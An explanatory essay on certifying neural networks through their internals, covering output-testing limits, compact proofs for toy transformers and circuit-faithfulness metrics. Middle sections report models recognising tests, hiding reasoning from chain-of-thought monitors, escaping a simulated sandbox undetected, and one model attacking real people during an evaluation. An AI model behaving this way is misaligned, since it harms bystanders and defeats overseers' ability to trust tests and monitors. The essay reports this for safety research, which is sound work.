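# Checking a neural network's internal workings to certify its behaviour

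## What output tests leave open and what inspecting internals could add

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Developers choose the process and the examples, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, and usually nobody knows what it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes an "interpretability gap" between what these systems can do and what people understand about how they do it.

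For that reason people mostly judge a network by output testing, which means running it on inputs and examining what it produces. But anyone who holds the weights can see every number in the network, so in principle they could work out why it behaves as it does and use that knowledge to show that it will keep behaving that way. The verifier is the person or program that decides whether to accept such a claim. It could be a regulator, a developer's safety team or a piece of proof-checking software. The verifier needs a certificate, which is evidence it can check that either establishes a stated property for every input in a stated set or bounds how often the property fails.

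While it processes an input, a neural network computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed after training. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one recognisable thing, such as an edge in a picture or an open bracket in a line of code. A circuit is a part of the network, including its connections, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. A mechanism is the procedure by which the weights turn inputs into outputs, described in fewer steps than a list of cases would take.

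Suppose a network adds two ten-digit numbers. There are 10^20 possible pairs, far too many to test. If the network adds the way children learn to, column by column with a carry, the verifier needs to check only 100 pairs of digits in the units column and 200 in each of the other nine columns (every pair with and without a carry), or 1,900 cases in total. But these checks are enough only if the network really works by columns. If some stray connection lets the seventh digit interfere with the third on a few rare inputs, the network can pass all 1,900 checks and still get some sums wrong. Faithfulness is how closely a description of a mechanism matches what the network actually computes.

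Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before they did so for AI safety. Barez and colleagues recount that in the 1990s some were extracting finite-state automata (small tables of rules for moving from one state to the next) from networks that read sequences. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. Others soon found single units in text networks that track quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Chris Olah and colleagues turned findings like these into a research programme on circuits in 2020, and by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights. The field is now called mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether its present methods are enough to deal with the failures that matter most for safety.

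### What a clean test record shows

Output testing has a limit that follows from simple probability. Suppose a network fails on an unknown fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws N inputs independently from the same source. The chance that every run comes out clean is (1 − p)^N. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against a large p. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

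(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If N independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

At 95% confidence, a thousand runs without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and a million support a bound of three in a million. A bound of one in a billion needs three billion runs without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that only to about 4.6 billion, but each tenfold cut in the bound needs ten times as many runs.

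Whether anyone needs a bound of one in a billion depends on the use. A service that answers a hundred million requests a day and fails once in a million fails a hundred times a day. That hardly matters if the service gives restaurant opening hours. But developers increasingly deploy AI systems as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists critical national infrastructure among the places where agents may work. Agents also take longer to test. Three billion one-second queries take about 95 years of machine time, which a large company can spread over many machines. If each run is an hour-long task, the same number of runs takes about 340,000 years of machine time.

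In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the network fail, and they find failures far more efficiently than random sampling does. But the inputs they choose are not independent draws from those the network will receive in use, so a search that finds no failures does not give a 3/N bound on the failure rate.

The bound also covers only how often the network fails, but an attacker can deliberately choose an input that makes it fail. Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains one particular string of twelve lower-case letters. There are about 10^17 such strings, so random testing will almost certainly miss the right one, and the failure rate on ordinary inputs is practically zero. Someone who knows the string can trigger the misbehaviour in a single attempt.

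### Tests that models recognise

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use. This assumption is doubtful for current models, because they can often tell a test from real use, or at least suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release testing of leading models and warns that several of the properties that make them possible to oversee are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

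Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than only consider it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through the transcript of each behavioural audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readouts from the model's internals connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. Inspecting internals helps here because a model can be aware of a test without showing it in the text. However, the score depends on a judge's reading of the readouts, and cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour,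 or in which direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse than usual, although one would expect it to behave better and make the test results too favourable. An incident in July 2026 suggests this. During a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the episode in simulated copies of the evaluation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less prominently. The researchers recommend that evaluators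 treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Because of test awareness, a clean record in the arithmetic above bounds the failure rate only on inputs that look like tests. The failure rate on other inputs could be higher or lower. A tester can't correct for this by adding a margin, because test awareness doesn't always make models look better by a known amount.

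### Written reasoning that shows less of the computation

Current language models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is an output like any other, but it has let overseers see with little effort how a model arrives at its actions. Often, a second AI model reads the first one's reasoning and actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. This works as long as the first model writes out its important steps.

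Models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the drop "a substantial decrease". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes this description and argues that developers should publish regular indicators of the trend.

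UK AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can reason without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems estimated at about 6 minutes. The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models do this better than older ones, although they struggle to sustain it when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The test does not measure how often they would do it unasked.

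An overseer who cannot rely on a model's reasoning has to judge it by its actions, and UK AISI tested that case too. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only what they did. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure is for a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused. For a newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, the share was 32%. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

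In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue. They measured two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on other models' text can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but most of the causes they identify are things developers do to improve models, so developers are unlikely to stop unprompted.

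*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training objective that makes written reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models where it had become less useful. It also distinguishes three ways that reading a chain of thought can fail: the text may omit information the monitor needs, the information may be there but hard to follow, or the text may be clear and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. Better monitors can help with the last two but not with missing information, which is the problem that would arise if a model reasoned without writing its reasoning down. It is still unknown how well the gains from this training would survive further training or a model that adapts to evade the monitor. Meanwhile, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, that some of the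 properties they track are weakening faster than they had expected.

A step that a model never writes down still takes place somewhere in its activations, because the activations are the computation. But people may not be able to read it there.

### An older argument about software

The idea that understanding a system helps to certify it is older than these models. An early version appeared in a short post on verification and transparency on a forum for AI safety research. The post defined verification as using a program to prove whether a system has some property. For example, a proof might show that a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, works correctly, or that small changes to an input don't change how a neural network classifies it. The post defined transparency as using tools to make it clear how a system works, for instance by publishing its source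 code or showing what kinds of input a neuron responds to. It claimed that the two are closely related, because people want a system to be transparent so that they can establish facts about it.

Verification starts with a stated proposition, which a program then tries to prove or disprove. Transparency gives people an object to study, which makes many propositions easier to prove, including some that nobody had thought of beforehand. A person might notice something in the object, prove it, and use the proof to find the next question. This suits neural networks rather well, because it is often unclear at the outset what one ought to prove about them.

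One reader of the post objected that its examples showed only that transparency makes verification possible, which is a weaker claim than that the two are alike. The author acknowledged the gap in the explanation and added the converse, that proving enough properties of a system gives you a view of how it works. Another reader pointed out a drawback of type checking. Many programming languages require each value to have a declared type, which lets the compiler rule out certain errors before the program runs and helps people read the code. But the compiler also rejects some harmless programs, because it cannot determine that the offending line would never run. The author replied that this can be a benefit if there is good reason to exclude whatever the tools cannot check.

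A programmer who wants to be transparent can hand over the source code, which already exists and was written to be read. A neural network has no source code in that sense, which causes much of the difficulty in inspecting it. Its weights are more like machine code, and someone has to reconstruct a readable version before it can help a verifier.

### What an internal check could deliver

Work on network internals aims at several kinds of result, and they differ a great deal in what they would guarantee.

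The most demanding approach is a proof. It starts from the weights and shows, in steps a program can check, that the network has the stated property on every input in the stated set, or on at least a stated share of them. In the addition example, it would establish that the output is the correct sum for all 10^20 pairs. A proof involves no confidence level or assumption about sampling, and it holds whether or not the network can recognise a test. However, the guarantee covers only the stated property, so a proof about sums does not cover anything else the network does. A proof does not require understanding the mechanism, but without that understanding it may have to go through the cases more or less one by one. Compact proofs are an attempt to use the mechanism to keep the proof short.

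A solver-checked circuit description instead guarantees that the description is faithful on some set of inputs, meaning that the circuit and the network agree on every input in the set. A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The verifier gives it the network and the proposed circuit, and it searches the set for an input on which the two disagree. For the adding network, this check would expose the stray connection between the seventh digit and the third. It does not show that the behaviour is good, since a circuit can faithfully describe a network that misbehaves. Somebody still has to examine the circuit and prove that it has the desired property, which ought to be easier than proving it for the network directly.

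A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's average behaviour, such as its failure rate, deduced from the weights rather than inferred from sampled runs. By the rule of three, sampling would need about three billion runs without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a billion, whereas a mechanistic estimate might reach that figure without those runs. The estimate could be wrong, and unless it comes with a proven limit on its error, the verifier has to rely on the method's record in cases where sampling could confirm the answer. Failures are common in those cases, so the record provides the least evidence about the method's accuracy on rare failures, where it would be most useful.

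The last thing inspecting internals could add is an alarm. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as deception or error, can run alongside a network and flag individual inputs as they come in. This gives operators a chance to stop a particular run, but no advance guarantee of how the network will behave. The probe also needs testing, and the rule of three applies again. If a probe catches all of 3,000 staged deceptions, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in a thousand deceptions that resemble the staged ones.

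### The argument in five premises

The case for certifying a network by its internals, at a cost people could afford, can be set out as five premises.

1. Output tests leave a gap that matters.
2. The behaviour in question comes from a mechanism shorter than a list of cases.
3. Researchers can find that mechanism and show that their description of it is faithful.
4. Once they have it, checking the certificate costs less than testing would.
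5. Someone can state the property of concern precisely.

There is a good case for inspecting a network's internals when failures are rare and serious, or when the network may behave differently during tests than in use. The case is much weaker when failures are common and mild, because a few thousand ordinary runs will show how often they occur.

The second is true of the adding network by construction, but it would be false of a network that had memorised a telephone directory, because the shortest description of that network is roughly the directory itself. A large language model presumably has some behaviours of each kind, and nobody can say in advance which kind a dangerous one would be.

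The third and fourth concern different kinds of work, though they are easy to confuse. A certificate can be very hard to find and easy to check, like the solution to a sudoku. A regulator might care only about checking it, but someone still has to find it. If that takes more work than three billion test runs, testing is the more practical option.

As for the fifth, nobody has yet written down "never deceives its user" in terms of inputs and outputs that a proof could use, whereas "returns the correct sum" takes one line. The forum post's distinction still applies here. An overseer who cannot yet state the proposition may learn a good deal from studying the network, but has nothing to give to a proof checker.

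The four kinds of result depend on these premises to different degrees. An alarm does not need the second or third, as long as some signal in the activations correlates with the bad behaviour, and it can be trained on labelled examples of the property instead of a definition. An estimate needs structure in the weights that a calculation can exploit, but perhaps not structure a person would recognise as an explanation. A solver-checked description needs the second and third premises in full. A short proof about a behaviour that worries people needs all five.

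## Proofs that use a known mechanism

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is still the clearest test of whether knowing a network's mechanism makes proofs shorter. It uses a small network that picks the largest number in a list, a task where researchers can work out the mechanism and the property to be proved is easy to state.

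### The task and the theorem

In the task, which the researchers call Max-of-K, the input is a list of K whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest of them. With a vocabulary of v values (here 64), there are v^K possible inputs. Most of the work used K = 4, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million inputs. That was the longest list for which the researchers could feasibly run the network on every input to measure its exact accuracy.

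The network is a very small transformer, the design behind current language models. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and here each number is a token. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the copies gave the correct answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

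The researchers prove a lower bound b on each copy's accuracy, meaning that the network gives the right answer on at least a fraction b of the v^K inputs. The proof combines a program that computes b from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. To prove the bound for a particular network, they run the program on its weights and record every step.

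The argument is short and doesn't change from one copy to the next, so nearly all of the proof's length is the record of the run, and anyone checking the proof has to go through the same arithmetic. The proof's length is therefore roughly the amount of computation, which the researchers count in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). The count excludes the time people spent studying the network beforehand. The proofs also don't account for the small rounding errors of computer arithmetic, which the researchers leave to future work.

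Some proofs need no understanding of the network. A program that always returns zero as its lower bound on accuracy needs almost no computation and is never wrong. A program that runs the network on all v^K inputs returns the exact accuracy but needs the most computation. A verifier can also run half the inputs, count the rest as failures and prove a lower bound of about 50%. Jason Gross, who led the study, described this baseline in a 2025 interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Without understanding, the accuracy one can prove grows only in proportion to the computation. Knowledge of the mechanism helps if it gives a better bound for the same computation.

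### How the network picks the largest number

A transformer's attention head gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. In the trained networks, a token's score depends almost entirely on the size of its number, rising by about 1.24 for each increase of 1. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network usually outputs the largest number.

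Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists contain nothing larger. The order of the list hardly matters. Removing the effect of position on the scores changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. A direct path also carries the last number in the list to the output, with little effect.

### Cheaper proofs

The step that reduces computation the most uses very little of this description. Attention produces a weighted average, and Gross and colleagues use this to show that a mixture of wrong numbers can cause an error only if repeating one of them would too. For example, the network must be right on the list (12, 31, 50, 7) if it is right on all the simpler lists that keep the 50 and the final 7 and use only one of the other two numbers, such as (12, 12, 50, 7) and (31, 31, 50, 7). The final 7 stays fixed because the network gives its answer from the last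 position, so the number there has a special role.

A simpler list contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most v³ (262,144) such combinations, however long the original list is. For each combination, the program accounts for the number of copies of the third number and uses the least favourable order. The computation for this "cubic" proof scales roughly as v³K², and the proof establishes an average accuracy of 95.3%. It takes about 34 million operations, compared with about 140 trillion for brute force. Gross told Filan that the proof needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

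A proof that takes fewer than v³ steps cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it must rely more on the mechanism. Since small numbers get little attention, the program can group all numbers well below the largest and consider only the worst case for that group. If the network might fail in that case, the program counts the whole group as failures. This "sub-cubic" proof establishes an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

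The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how the program combines worst cases. Suppose one part of the network adds between 0 and 10 to the right answer's lead, and another part always subtracts the same amount, so together they have no effect. A program that takes each part's worst case separately will combine an addition of 0 with a subtraction of 10, and allow for a loss of 10 that never happens. Gross and colleagues reduce this overestimate by moving the average of one part into the other before they take the worst cases. Without that step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

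The program can also reduce computation by approximating large tables of numbers with simple patterns. The table of attention scores has 64 rows and 64 columns, but it is close to "rank one", meaning that each entry is nearly the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The program can compute this pattern quickly and put a limit on the remainder. The table below gives the main families of proof, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks. The letter d stands for the network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token (here, 32).

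| Proof | Cost grows as | FLOPs, roughly | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1)·K·d | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³·K² | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²·K² + v²·d | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Simple pattern for scores | v²·K² + v·d² + v²·d | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Simple pattern for direct path | v²·K² + v·d + v²·d | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| Simple patterns for both | v²·K² + v·d² + v·d + v²·d | 2^21 | 61.0% |
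| Scores bounded matrix by matrix | v²·K² + v·d + v²·d | 2^21 | 31.6% |
| The same, with a simple pattern for the direct path | v²·K² + v·d + v²·d | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The proofs in the rows below the sub-cubic proof are less accurate and save almost no computation at this size. They check the scores and the direct path faster, but checking the copying step still takes v²·d operations, and the researchers found no faster way to do it.

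The reduction in computation is clearer for longer lists, because each extra number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. With K = 20, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and establishes an accuracy of at least 88.4%. For lists of five and ten numbers, it establishes lower bounds of 94.1% and 91.4%.

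Sampling is still a better way to find the average accuracy alone. The researchers used it to estimate the true accuracy for K = 20, and got 99.5%. The proof leaves more than a tenth of the inputs unsettled, so it doesn't help a verifier who wants a failure rate of one in a billion. But it gives certainty about the inputs it does cover, because the program counts particular groups of lists on which the network cannot fail. A verifier can also give some groups more weight without changing the proof, for instance if an attacker is likely to choose them, although the resulting bound may be much worse.

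### Why nobody has to trust the explanation

People usually have to judge whether a researcher's description of a mechanism is right. A common test is ablation, which means deleting or scrambling the parts of the network that the description treats as unimportant and checking whether the behaviour remains. Gross and colleagues call their proofs a "pessimal ablation", in which the program sets everything the description leaves out to the worst values it could take.

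A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false certificate. Suppose someone claims, slightly wrongly, that the scores depend only on a token's size. The program measures or bounds the difference between the claim and the actual weights, and certifies a lower accuracy to allow for it. If the claim is badly wrong, the certified accuracy may fall to zero, but it never rises above the true accuracy. A regulator could accept such a proof from a developer it does not trust, or from an AI system. Gross told Filan that this is one reason to want proofs, since a system that automates interpretability needs a target it cannot reach by cheating.

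The length of the proof matters as well as the bound. If explanations were judged only on faithfulness, the best explanation of a network would be the whole network. A proof based on that explanation amounts to brute force, so its length shows that the explanation simplifies nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for judging work on mechanisms, treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

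Gross and colleagues looked for this relation in 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. They measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the quantities it has to look up rather than deduce. Brute force looks up the network's preference for each of 64 answers on each of 16.8 million inputs, about 2^30 quantities. The cubic proof looks up about 2^14, and the sub-cubic proofs 2^12 or 2^13. By this measure, the shorter proofs generally use more understanding.

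Proofs that use a known mechanism also have looser bounds, but among proofs of the same kind and length, the bound tends to be tighter when the explanation is more faithful. In the proof strategy where this trend was clearest, how close a network's score table was to rank one accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. For longer lists the figure was between 22% and 42%. The relation is loose, and the evidence comes from one toy task.

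### Small errors that compound

The score table is the product of four matrices derived from the weights. Once the researchers remove the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looks like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two tokens' scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a token's number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is too small to cancel that difference.

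But computing the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. Faster methods put an upper limit on the noise without computing it. One multiplies together the most that each remainder can stretch any input, which gives a limit of about 43. Another works through the matrices one at a time, taking time proportional to the number of weights, and gives 97. A cruder method based on the sum of the squared entries gives 2,732. With a limit of 97, the program must allow for noise that outweighs a lead of nearly 14 steps, and with a limit of 2,732, for noise that outweighs even the largest possible lead of 63 steps.

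A more careful method that multiplies out some of the matrices lowers the limit to 7.94. With the careful method for the scores and a simple pattern for the direct path, the researchers could prove 63.5% accuracy for this network. When they worked matrix by matrix instead, they could prove only 29.3% for the same network, using the same account of how it picks the largest number.

The limits are so loose because random errors usually point in different directions and partly cancel, while a fast worst-case calculation has to allow for all of them lining up. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. In their network, the product of the four separate stretches is about 30, but the true stretch of the combined remainder is 7.6, so the fast method overstates it about fourfold. If every layer of a deeper network multiplied the overstatement by four, it would reach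 about a millionfold after ten layers.

This is a problem for the premise that behaviour comes from a mechanism that can be described more briefly than a list of cases. The procedure that produces the right answer may well be short, but a proof must also establish that nothing else in the network interferes, and there may be no short reason for that. Gross and colleagues suspect that there often is none. Gross gave Filan the example of human growth. Describing the processes of growth is enough to explain how a person grows, but a proof that the person will grow must also show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses.

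Most research on mechanisms does not attempt anything like that second task. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may find one real pathway behind a behaviour but miss others, which makes it hard to tell whether that pathway is sufficient. In a compact proof, everything outside the known pathway counts as possible interference. Gross said that "essentially all" of the work in the existing proofs goes into the error terms for this interference, and very little into explaining how the network gets its answer.

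A program can handle the attention scores by multiplying a few matrices together, which is practical even in a large network. Nonlinearities are harder. These are steps that treat inputs differently depending on their value, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. When they sit between the matrices, the program can't multiply everything together beforehand and has to account for how the steps might combine. The Max-of-K network has no nonlinearities apart from the attention weights, but language models have them in nearly every layer. A follow-up study of networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) found that the nonlinearities were the hardest part to compress.

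Gross described two ways to deal with the noise. Developers could train a network further to suppress it, or to arrange the useful parts so that they provably do not interfere. Or verifiers could give up the worst-case guarantee and estimate the noise, assuming it behaves like noise.

### Networks that combine permutations

A second toy task tested whether compact proofs could settle a disagreement about a mechanism. The networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Each network receives two permutations of five objects and must name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine in this way a group.

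Two earlier papers had given different explanations of such networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same experimental setup but described the network in terms of cosets, which are sets of related permutations that a given neuron treats alike. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identified structure that both had missed. The neurons correspond to pairs of points from a small, symmetrical set, and each permutation rearranges the points in that set. In the simplest case for five objects, the set is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

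The verifier program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. This network treats all 14,400 inputs alike, so a single run shows whether it is always right and by what margin. The verifier then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

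Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For a network with m hidden neurons and a group with n elements, running time grows as about m·n³ for brute force and about m·n² for their proof. These formulas ignore constant factors, and the measured times were closer together, at 2.20 seconds for brute force and 0.75 seconds for the proof. The proof established at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing for about half of the 100. The average lower bound on accuracy was 50.4%.

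The researchers found that many of the networks with poor bounds did not fit the explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been constant varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the required pairs of points were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%. The researchers say they discovered these gaps in their understanding by trying to prove bounds and failing.

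A tight bound strongly supports an explanation, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against it. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network, although the patterns it describes were present in all 100. It leaves so much unspecified that the worst-case error exceeds the margin. Wu and colleagues also caution that turning an informal explanation into a program involves judgement, and that some of their worst-case assumptions for the coset proof may have been harsher than necessary.

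The coset paper supported its account by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets and got results in the same direction. The proof was therefore a more demanding test than the experiments in this case, although the networks were small enough to check completely in about two seconds.

### Towards language models

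In these studies people wrote each proof strategy by hand, which would be infeasible for a model with thousands of mechanisms. In 2025 Gross was advising a project to generate proofs automatically from replacement networks. A replacement network is a sparser network that researchers train to imitate part of the original so that they can read its features. The project used crosscoders, which are replacement networks that describe many layers with a single set of features.

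*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out how such a proof would work. The crosscoder predicts the activations at every layer, and the program limits how far the real activations can be from the prediction. If ε is the largest possible error at one layer, then the error at the next layer is at most

K·ε + (new error at that layer),

where K now stands for the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Whenever K is greater than 1, old errors grow at each layer, and this is the same compounding as in the Max-of-K network.

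Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. Going through every combination of features would take too long, so the proof treats each neuron as responding only to the strongest feature that reaches it and counts all the others as error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature made up on average only 30% of the total input to a neuron. Adding a penalty for interactions when training the crosscoder raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reproduced the activations. In one of the model's layers, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

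The method's bounds are informative within a single layer of neurons, but for a complete language model they are still so loose that they rule nothing out. It is also unclear how much computation the method would save. The computation needed to check interactions grows with the square of the number of features. Gross and Filan tried to compare this with the computation needed to run the model on all the data, but they could not settle which was larger, and Gross conceded that the crosscoder might save nothing. The theorem would also cover only the model's average performance on a chosen collection of text, and we could infer little from it about performance on other text.

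Other researchers have tried to certify smaller pieces of a network. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes explicit certificates for individual transformer blocks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) use solvers to verify circuits and replacement networks, but these tools cannot yet handle a full language model.

In 2025 Gross predicted that nobody would get compact proofs about deployed models, apart from trivial ones that run the model on nearly everything and merge a few almost identical cases, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. He thought most explanations more complicated than that would make the bound vacuous. He also criticised the habit of explaining a small part of a network on a small part of its data, because the resulting proof is hardly shorter than running the network on that data.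 A useful proof has to account for most of the network on most of its inputs.

He saw no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs if developers were willing to change the model. For a very high-stakes use, they might retrain it until its workings matched the explanation closely enough to support a proof. Retraining would be expensive and difficult, and the proof would apply only to the retrained model, which might be less capable than the original.

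## Checking that a circuit description matches the network

In a compact proof, any mismatch between the explanation and the network lowers the certified accuracy, so nobody has to check the explanation separately. Most circuit descriptions come without such a proof. Researchers find a part of the network that seems to produce a behaviour, test it experimentally and report a score for its faithfulness. A verifier relying on the circuit needs to know what that score measures and whether a program could prove the match instead.

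### Scoring a circuit by experiment

In an ablation test, researchers run the network on an input x and overwrite every activation outside the circuit with some other value. The circuit is faithful on x to the extent that the output of this altered run, F(x), matches the output of the untouched network, M(x). The simplest summary over many inputs is the circuit error, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* as the share of tested inputs on which the two runs give different answers. A certificate needs the stricter guarantee that F(x) and M(x) differ by at most δ for every x in the stated set, where δ is a tolerance that the verifier chooses in advance.

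The experimenter has to decide what to overwrite and what to put in its place. The new value could be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from some other input. These choices sound like details, but they change the score a great deal, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They rescored the best-studied circuit in a language model, which belongs to GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The test looks at how far the network's score for the right name (Mary) leads its score for the wrong one (John):

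faithfulness = 100% × (lead in the altered run) / (lead in the full network).

The paper that introduced the circuit reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues overwrote individual connections instead of whole components, the score rose substantially, and the median was well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. The score tended to be lower when the replacement values came from another sentence instead of an average.

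The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full network's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total lead by the network's gives 73%, but averaging the percentages for the two sentences (50% and 1,000%) gives 525%. On real sentences, the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

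Checking a circuit is difficult partly because the replacement values help define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer. They knew its true mechanism because its weights came from a compiled program instead of training. The network uses one connection only to get each token's position, which is the same for every input. Overwriting that connection with zeros destroys this information, but overwriting it with the value from another input preserves it. Neither test is wrong, but the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the first.

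Scores can also lead researchers to pick the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes automated searches with 30 random seeds per task. In some comparisons, the faithfulness score favoured the worse of two circuits of the same size found by the same method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists 59 scores for circuits from one search method, each measured on the kind of data used to find the circuit. Seventeen were below 0.3, where 1 means matching the full network, and four were no better than overwriting everything.

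A circuit can score well and still leave out part of what the network does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from completeness (whether the circuit includes every component the network uses for the task) and minimality (whether the circuit could be smaller). It notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Agreement on a single input is even weaker evidence, because a circuit that computes quite a different function can happen to give the same answer as the network on that input, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) illustrates.

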